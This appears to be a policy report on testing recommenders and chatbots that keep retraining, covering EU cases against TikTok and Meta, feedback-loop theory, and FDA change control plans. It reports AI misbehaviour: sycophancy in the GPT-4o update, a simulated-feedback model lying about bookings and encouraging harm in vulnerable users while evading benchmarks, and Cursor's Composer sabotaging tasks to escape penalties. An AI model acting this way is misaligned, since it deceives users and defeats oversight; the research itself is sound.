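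The same duty came up again in January 2026, when the European Commission said it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok and submitted a report before adding Grok's functions to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By then, people in the EU had apparently suffered serious harm, including from manipulated sexual images. The Commission also extended an older inquiry into X's feed to cover the switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

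### The findings on addictive design

The European Commission has since moved from a single feature to the basic design of social media apps. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as the time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. A short A/B test could have tracked both.

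TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). On 10 July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It wants their owner, Meta, to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make the recommender depend less on engagement. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the legal basis is contestable and that the announcement is best understood as strategic and symbolic.

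A separate finding on 24 July concerned children's accounts on TikTok. If 16- and 17-year-olds make their accounts public, the feed can recommend their videos to any other user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

The finding of 6 November is the most relevant to testing because it concerns what the recommender does. The European Commission preliminarily found that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the "For You" feed offers, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Officials told Martin that they had obtained internal data and documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because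 the concern was repetition.

The investigators also found that TikTok's techniques for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The testing methods are kept secret so that platforms can't game them, and outsiders therefore can't judge how well they work. If they work, the Commission could test a new feed in a similar way before launch, provided the platform gave it access to a working version.

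Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, wants binding design rules and points to two earlier Amnesty International studies that documented how the feed can lead children towards depressive and suicidal content. The KIDS Act, a bill the Commission proposed in September, includes one such rule. It would stop platforms from relying only on engagement when they recommend content to children.

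The findings against TikTok were still preliminary in mid-November 2026. TikTok can examine the evidence, reply in writing and propose changes, and the Commission will consult a board of advisers before it decides (Euronews, *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says*, 2026). If the Commission confirms the findings, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

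### Is this a pre-market test?

The DSA requires an assessment before some launches, but not a pre-market test like RDW's. RDW ran its own tests and could refuse approval, whereas under the DSA the platform judges its own product, chooses the method, and can launch without waiting for an answer. A self-assessment can also overlook the platform's own part in a problem. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* reviewed the reports that platforms published in November 2025 and found no substantive progress on risks to elections and public debate, with platforms still mostly blaming "bad actors".

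The duty still has some force. In the TikTok Lite case, the Commission could act on the missing assessment without first proving that the rewards programme had harmed anyone, and TikTok suspended the programme within two days. That worked because a rewards programme is a distinct new feature that officials can see. A gradual change in what a feed recommends is much harder to notice, and officials spent two and a half years building the means to investigate it.

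Requiring official approval for every change would be a mistake, because platforms adjust their feeds constantly and a regulator that could veto each adjustment would have a lot of influence over what people read and watch. A narrower rule would cover only launches with a critical impact and require platforms to report a few fixed measures, such as minors' night-time use, alongside whatever else they choose to test.

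Such a rule would also have to define when a launch begins, because Article 34 doesn't specify whether an A/B test counts as deploying a function. If it does, the assessment has to rely on replay, estimates and simulation. Otherwise, a platform with 45 million users could test a risky feature on 1% of them, or 450,000 people, before assessing the risks.

The assessment would be better done in two stages. The platform would write a first version from old records and simulations before any live user saw the feature. It would then run a small trial, stopping if it reached set limits, and add the results to the assessment before general release. For TikTok Lite, the platform could have offered the points to several thousand consenting adults and checked how late they stayed up. A trial on adults wouldn't show how children respond, so the first general release should also have been for adults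 only.

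## Does a test result still hold after the system learns from its users?

A small trial of TikTok Lite would have measured one version of the app, but the feedback loop between a recommender and its users soon changes the system. Some chatbot developers now create a similar loop by retraining their models on users' ratings and emoji reactions. How long a test result stays accurate depends on how much each retraining changes the system and whether its behaviour eventually stabilises.

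### A model that changes its own data

Most of the theory of machine learning assumes that a model's predictions have no effect on what they predict, just as a weather forecast has no effect on the rain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out what happens when predictions do have an effect. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant may default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

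Let $\theta$ stand for a model's weights and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that people produce when that model is in use. A developer who retrains on the latest data chooses the next weights by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on one example $z$. The developer releases the model with weights $\theta_t$, collects the resulting data, and finds the weights with the lowest average error on that data. A model is a stable point if this procedure returns the same weights.

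Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

- $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the weights change by a given amount.
- $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change when the data or the weights change.
- $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error rises around its lowest point. If it is large, the data determine the best weights firmly.

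Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below one, the distance shrinks every time. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, so every driver takes it and causes a jam. The app retrains and predicts a jam, everyone avoids the road, and the next version predicts a clear road again.

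The theorem assumes an error function with a simpler shape than those of large neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to such networks by treating the data as a response to the model's predictions instead of its weights. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a broad class of algorithms that update continually. But a regulator can't check the condition before launch, because $\varepsilon$ depends on how users will react.

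### An invented feed

The following numbers are invented. Suppose sensational items fill 20% of a feed when a regulator tests it before launch. People click on them, the platform retrains on the clicks, and each retraining moves the share from $p$ to

$$0.1+0.7p$$

The share goes from 20% to 24%, then to 26.8%, 28.8% and 30.1%. It settles where retraining no longer changes it:

$$p=0.1+0.7p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{0.1}{0.3}\approx33\%$$

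Each retraining shrinks the gap to the stable point by 30%, so after eight retrainings the feed is within one percentage point of it. A platform that retrains every night would get there in just over a week.

The test was sound. If the regulator counted 10,000 recommendations, the margin of error was about 0.8 percentage points either way, but that covers only random error in sampling the launch version. The first retraining moves the share of sensational items by five times that margin. If the law allowed at most 25% sensational items, the feed would pass at launch and break the rule after the second retraining, even though nobody had lied or changed the code.

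With a factor of 1.1 instead of 0.7, the share would not stabilise below 100%. It would rise from 20% to 32%, then to 45% and 60%, and fill the feed at the sixth retraining.

### Why a stable point can be a bad one

At 33%, the invented feed predicts its users' clicks as well as any retrained version could. Stability means only that the model fits the behaviour it helps to create. The bank's model can also be stable, because its predicted default rates can match the real ones exactly even if some borrowers who defaulted would have repaid a cheaper loan.

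A stable model may not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point above 50 in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A model that predicts 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. If the model predicts 83%, the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but the average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A regulator should not want a recommender to improve its accuracy in the same way, by making people's tastes more extreme.

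Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, stable models are close to the lowest-error model when the model has little influence on the data. With more influence, retraining can converge to the model with the highest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes such a case, with $\varepsilon$ between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

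An update to GPT-4o went wrong after OpenAI trained the model on users' ratings. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the new version.

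| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update |
| 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and changed its standing instructions that night |
| 28 April | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account on 2 May added that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain exactly how much the ratings contributed.

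OpenAI had tested the version that it released, so the model did not drift after the test. But the A/B test was weak because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked an answer at the time. A model trained on that reward will probably do well on such a test even if its behaviour has changed in other ways.

User approval is a poor safeguard against flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. Brief conversations with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. People also preferred such models, so a system that learns from their ratings can become more sycophantic.

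OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some versions to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, because the expert testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had, and the old process didn't require anyone to act on it.

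### Training on simulated users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown in simulation that training on ratings could cause worse harm than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

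Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users their flight was booked, because the simulated users couldn't see the error and rated bad news poorly. As a therapy chatbot, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in people who wanted approval for them.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the background information in the prompt described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

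Standard tests mostly missed the change. Even when every user was susceptible, training often did not change the model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. If a model harmed that 2% in 80% of their conversations and harmed nobody else, a random sample of 1,000 real conversations would contain about 16 harmful ones, but a benchmark whose questions give no hint of a vulnerable user might elicit no harmful responses. Testers therefore need conversations like those in training, and usually only the developer has them.

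Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores, so a regulator who relied on those scores could overestimate the model's safety. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked somewhat better. But in the booking task, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip.

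Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, asked whether a tester could predict which models would become harmful. They trained 11 models with up to 14 billion weights in three of these settings, with half the users susceptible. Larger models became less harmful than small ones in the therapy setting, but more harmful when a general-purpose chatbot gave advice or discussed politics.

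Most of the seven safety benchmarks did not predict later harm. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which predicted harm well in the advice setting (a correlation of −0.87 between safer scores and later harm) but not in the therapy setting. The models' behaviour before training also predicted little. Three models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights, all initially treated susceptible and other users alike, but the smallest became more harmful than much smaller models.

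Safety training offered some protection. Two models of about 7 billion weights that had never received it became roughly as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while chat models of about 7 billion weights showed little or no harm. Eshuijs and colleagues used a training method that reinforces only answers the model already tends to give, so if safety training makes a harmful answer rare, the model has trouble learning it.

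Both experiments used simulated users, who may be easier to exploit than real ones. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people would reward a harmful answer, and it is hard to deny that such a minority exists.

Some kinds of drift are easier to catch because rerunning standard safety benchmarks reveals them. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that repeated self-training with praise from well-meaning simulated users weakened models' refusals of harmful requests, and that the benchmarks detected this.

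### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tried a similar approach with the public, using the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people leave on about one in 1,000 of the Meta AI chatbot's messages (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The researchers first trained a model to predict these reactions. Its predictions correlated closely with live results (0.95) across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had optimised for Love.

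They then used the predictions as a reward and compared three versions in a live test, with about a million prompts each.

| Version | Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end chats. It asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and the aggressive version sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn. Safety scores also fell in both optimised versions. The predictor correctly forecast that Love reactions would rise but did not detect the needless goodbyes. Han and colleagues found those by reading the answers and comparing them with answers from a version not trained on Love reactions.

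Meta's chatbots with invented characters have gone through many more rounds of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of them released to users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger after the public launch in July 2024. Meta trained each new version partly on recent conversations and compared it with the previous one for seven days. Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement. Over the project, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so repeated training can also improve a system.

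Version 12 failed because it had adapted too closely to Meta's automatic judge. Before release, the judge rated the new version's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. A measure of how much people used the chatbots then fell by 2.9%. Meta adopted a rule that the judge should favour a new version in less than 65% of comparisons. Treating a very good score as a warning is unusual, but it makes sense when the developer has trained the model to score well with that judge.

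Composer, a programming model from the company Cursor, has the shortest cycle. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a version trained on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass a set of automatic tests. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

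Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. It deliberately issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples. It also put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second behaviour when it monitored how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they want working code. That is persuasive for programming, where users soon notice a bad edit, but much less so for a companion chatbot, whose flattery users may enjoy.

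### How strong are the loops in real recommenders?

The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok concerns a feedback loop for individual users, in which the more a person interacts with a subject, the more videos about it they see. Measuring how retraining changes everyone's feed is harder, because it requires a comparison with a similar feed whose model isn't retrained.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, notes that earlier research mostly judged changes to recommenders by narrow, short-term measures and often overlooked how the system adapts afterwards. It explains its own findings by a helpful feedback loop, in which the intervention made the recommender take in fresh, informative data that let it correct errors in its estimates of what people like. It also cites large field experiments whose outcomes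 depended heavily on the design of the algorithm.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated periodic retraining using real data from online shopping and music streaming. As simulated users followed more recommendations, each person's choices could become more varied, while demand often concentrated on popular items. For example, suppose 100 people each listen to a different band, and a recommender then adds the same five popular bands to everyone's list. Each person now hears six bands instead of one, but if they play all six equally, the five popular bands account for 83% of listening. A test that measured only the variety in each person's listening would show an improvement, even though listening overall had become more concentrated.

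This evidence doesn't show that every loop is strong or harmful. The factor of 0.7 in the invented feed could be much smaller in a real one. If the first retraining still raised the share of sensational items from 20% to 24%, but each later change was only a tenth of the one before, the share would settle at about 24.4%. A regulator could then rely on a test done after the first retraining.

A trial could therefore include several retrainings and measure the factor. In the invented feed, the first change is 4 points and the second is 2.8, so the ratio is 0.7, which gives the correct final share of 33%. But a small sampling error can change the estimate substantially. If the third measurement were 27.3% instead of 26.8%, the ratio would be 0.825 and the predicted share 43%. The calculation also works only if the ratio stays constant and trial users react as the public will.

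### Keeping a test result valid for longer

The most direct remedy is to limit what the system may learn. If the platform capped sensational items at 25% of the invented feed, retraining could not raise the share any further, and the regulator could test that worst case before launch. But a cap works only for something the platform can recognise and count, and training may produce a substitute, as it did when the booking assistant replaced lies with discouragement. For chatbots, a developer can leave user ratings out of the reward or give them a small weight, and measure the effect of that weight by comparing the chatbot with a version trained without ratings.

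Slower updates leave more time to test a system before it changes much. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes retraining with a penalty that slows change and prevents large jumps between versions. If the invented platform made only a quarter of each change, its share of sensational items would be about 26% after eight retrainings instead of nearly 33%. The share would still end at 33%, so slower updates are useful only if somebody tests the system in the meantime and can stop it.

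Repeat tests need to allow for chance. A model updated every five hours has about 34 versions a week. If each version is tested once with a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester can expect between one and two false alarms a week. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a "null test" to separate drift from noise. Testers compare two independent samples of answers from the same model, and any difference between them shows how much apparent drift chance can produce. The choice of test questions matters as much as the statistics. Repeating a benchmark would still have missed the harm to susceptible users that Williams and colleagues described, so some tests should use recent conversations, including ones with vulnerable people.

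Gradual change is easiest to see against a comparison group that stays on the launch version. The invented feed's share rises by less with each update, starting with 4 points, 2.8 and 2, so every update would pass a rule that allowed up to 5 points between successive versions. The total rise from the launch version is 13 points. Meta's seven-day tests of its character chatbots compared each new version with the one before, so they could not directly measure the combined effect of eight updates on users.

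Such a group has drawbacks. Its model gradually goes out of date, and its members see posts from creators who have adapted to the newer feed, which may hide part of the difference. The platform also has to give the group any safety fix, or it will repeat the mistake TikTok made with its control group. It could limit each person's time on the old version by moving new users in and earlier ones out, but if people leave after a month, the platform can't use the group to detect habits that take a year to form.

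## Can a regulator approve future retraining in advance?

US medical device law lets the FDA authorise future retraining in advance. When a maker applies to sell a device, it can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that describes how it will retrain the model and which tests each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can release versions that follow the plan without applying again. A comparison group can also show how far repeated updates have changed a system, but only once people are using the new versions.

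In December 2022, Congress created the legal basis for approving retraining in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

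### The three parts of a plan

The "description of modifications" lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a patient group that previously had little data. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

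The "modification protocol" explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data management:** how the maker will collect new data, how it will establish the right answer for each case, and how it will keep test cases away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
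- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version reaches hospitals, what the maker tells users, and how it monitors the device afterwards.

The "impact assessment" weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks.

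The FDA generally reviews the test results before a maker releases a significant change, but a maker with a plan produces the same evidence and keeps it in its own records. The maker commits to a pass mark before it knows the results, so it can't adjust the mark to fit them, but no official checks the results before patients encounter the new version. A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize, but the FDA can act only if somebody discovers the departure.

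### How the plan works for a patient monitor

One of the guidance's examples is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

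The guidance uses letters instead of numbers, so the following figures are invented. The original software detects 900 of the 1,000 real episodes in the test set, and the margin is three percentage points. Let $b$ be the number of episodes that only the old version detects, $c$ the number that only the new version detects, and $n$ the total. The change in sensitivity and its 95% margin of error are

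$$d=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \pm\,1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

In an example of a change that fits the plan, the retrained model misses 15 episodes that the old one detected but detects 10 that the old one missed, for a total of 895. Sensitivity has fallen by 0.5 points, with a range from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 0.5. Even a loss of 1.5 points is within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker updates the label, informs users, records the change and releases the new version.

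**A version that fails.** Another retrained model loses 40 episodes and gains 20. Its sensitivity falls by an estimated 2 points, with a range of 0.5 to 3.5. The version fails because the test can't rule out a loss of more than three points. The maker records the failure and does not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged data file.

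After retraining, the maker notices that the software can also predict instability before it begins. Sensitivity and false alarms are no worse than before, but the maker needs a new submission to advertise the prediction because this use falls outside the plan. The plan has no method for testing forecasts, and doctors who act on a forecast will treat some patients who would never have become unstable.

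Even a listed change can need a new submission if the maker doesn't test it as the protocol specifies. In another of the guidance's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The retraining goes as planned, but the company has to establish the right answers by a method that isn't in the protocol, so it has to apply again. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

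### Automatic and local updates

The FDA's guidance covers manual updates, in which a person reviews or approves the change, and automatic ones, in which software makes the change itself. The plan has to specify which kind the maker intends. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but warns that they are more complex and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for them. It also wants makers to discuss such plans with its staff before applying.

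Boundaries work well for a simple setting. If the patient monitor may only move its alarm threshold between two values, the maker can test a range of thresholds, including both extremes, before the device goes on sale. Boundaries work much less well if the software can change millions of weights, because no small set of tests covers all the possible combinations.

A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals, which makes testing harder. Suppose one hospital has only 20 episodes of instability to test its version on. Even if the software detects all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. A maker that adapts its model to each hospital therefore needs either large hospitals or a strong reason to believe results from one site apply to another.

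### Why so few devices have a plan

Most makers of AI devices have not used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), covered 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

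The researchers also checked how many of the 43 plans reported each of four recommended elements.

| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The public record for about 12 plans was therefore missing at least one element. The FDA may have seen the missing information during its review, but a hospital that buys such a device can't look up everything a future version has to achieve. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, which a busy doctor could easily miss, and only 30% on writing to users directly.

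Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers are still unknown. Lack of experience doesn't seem to be the main barrier, because makers with different levels of experience obtained plans.

Timing probably explains part of it, since the FDA did not publish its final guidance until December 2024. Cost may matter too. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for industry, confirms that plans are optional and that adding one to a device already on sale will probably require a new 510(k), the application used for most AI devices. A company that retrains every three months could avoid about 20 applications in five years, but one that expects a single update has much less to gain. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggests that companies may also be waiting for evidence that plans save time.

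A more basic problem is that a maker has to know what it will want to change before it has seen how the device performs in hospitals. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, point out that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes, and that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. A survey of companies that decided against a plan could show which of these reasons matters most. The 5.4% shouldn't be read as a failure rate, because some makers don't want to retrain a device that works.

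### A lung-scan update made under a plan

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a plan for future changes. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by IMVARIA staff, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients.

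| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and version 2 was correct for eight of them. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would occur 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement. But the plan required only that version 2 be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance, and it passed easily.

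A ten-point margin is generous for a product that finds 41% of cases. With a similar margin of error, a version that scored five points lower would also have passed. Four such updates could reduce sensitivity from 41% to 21% if each were compared only with the one before, so the FDA's advice to compare every version with the original is important here. Fibresolve's plan also requires each version to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity (the share of other patients correctly ruled out) above 80%.

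### When a maker reuses its test set

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list the reuse of the 300 patients as a limitation. Reuse kept costs down, because surgeons had taken tissue samples from nearly 95% of them to help confirm the diagnosis, and nobody could quickly assemble a similar group. But a test set becomes less informative each time a maker uses it to choose between versions.

Suppose a company trains 20 new versions that are all exactly as good as version 1, and tests every one on the same 83 patients with the disease. In the Fibresolve comparison, chance alone gave the difference in sensitivity a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. If the 20 differences were independent and roughly followed a normal distribution, the best would on average be 1.87 standard deviations above zero:

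$$1.87\times2.6\approx4.9\text{ percentage points}$$

The company could then release a version that appears five points better but is no better. That false gain is larger than the 3.6 points that Fibresolve gained. IMVARIA describes a single planned change, so there is no reason to think it chose its version this way.

Repeated attempts also weaken a pass mark that is supposed to keep out bad versions. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of $k$ such versions passes is, again assuming independence,

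$$1-0.95^k$$

This is 23% for five attempts and 64% for 20. Even honest developers who see which patients a rejected version got wrong will try to fix those errors, and the next version will then suit these 300 people better than it suits the public.

The FDA's guidance asks makers what they will do to prevent this bias but does not prescribe a method or a maximum number of uses. Several precautions are possible:

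- An outside organisation can hold the test set and tell the developers only whether a version passed.
- The plan can limit the number of attempts or make the pass mark stricter. With 20 attempts, a 0.25% chance of passing for each bad version keeps the overall risk at or below 5%.
- The maker can replace some of the cases before each update and test the old version on the new ones too.

New test cases are the best remedy, because they also keep the test up to date. The patients in the Fibresolve test come from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so even a perfectly protected test set would be little help in judging performance on scanners introduced since then. A plan should specify when the maker will retire a test set. The FDA already asks makers to record changes that fail, and an inspector who can see every attempt would know how much to trust the successful one.

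### The European rules on planned changes and feedback loops

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which normally need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the maker specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

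Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. They propose that, until official standards exist, retraining should count as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. Applied strictly, this cautious rule would leave little room for the exemption, because companies usually retrain a model to change its performance. It would be more useful to ask whether the new version stays within limits the assessor has approved and passes tests the assessor has seen.

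Medical devices must also comply with EU device law. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to that law. Freyer and colleagues report that the proposal was still under negotiation in late August 2026. They welcome it, and say that current rules often lead makers to sell devices with models that never change, because an update can trigger a new assessment.

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The US guidance has no matching rule, although its questions about data quality could lead a maker to consider the same problem.

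The patient monitor shows why a plan needs such a rule. A pattern in its signals might, for example, lead to a crisis in 80 of 100 patients if nobody intervened. The alarm sounds for all 100, staff treat them, and 60 of the 80 avoid the crisis. The hospital's records therefore show a crisis in only 20 of the 100. A model retrained on these records underestimates the pattern's danger and may stop sounding the alarm.

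The change control plan might not catch this mistake. If the test cases come from the same records, the alarms that helped to save the 60 patients count as false alarms. The retrained model would appear to have improved and could pass. To prevent this, the maker could ask doctors to judge whether each alarm was justified at the time, or use test cases from before the hospital installed the software.

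Article 15(4) doesn't limit how strong a feedback loop can be, so an assessor will have to decide what "as far as possible" means for each product. The Digital Omnibus delayed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The exemption in Article 43(4) will have little practical effect before those dates.

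### Could plans work for foundation models and recommenders?

A change control plan depends on a narrow purpose, a reference test set and a measurable pass mark. The patient monitor has all three, but foundation models and recommenders have only partial versions of some.

| What a plan needs | Foundation model | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Missing: customers decide what to use it for | Partly present: it ranks items, but people disagree about what a good ranking is |
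| Reference test set | Available for some abilities and for refusals, but not for every use | Missing for users' reactions, which depend on what the system shows them |
| Measurable pass mark | Possible for a single behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests | Possible for what a feed shows, but very difficult for its long-term effects |

The biggest obstacle for a foundation model is that it lacks a defined purpose, so nobody can list every use or every way an update might go wrong. A plan for GPT-4o would have stopped the update that made it flatter users only if somebody had thought to include a test for flattery. Freyer and colleagues similarly object that the EU proposal's planned changes can't accommodate open-ended learning or AI agents that consult changing databases.

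The FDA's experience is of little help so far. Its staff said in the webinar that the guidance applies to generative AI, which produces text or images, but makes no specific recommendations for it. As of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A plan is more promising for a product built on a foundation model, because the product can have a narrow purpose. Khan and Saeed consider a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care. The developer of the underlying model retrains it, and the chatbot starts to rank patients differently even though the company that sells it has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed recommend that the company test the chatbot again, including on separate groups of patients, and return to the last validated version while it does so. The company's contract should require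 the developer to report such changes.

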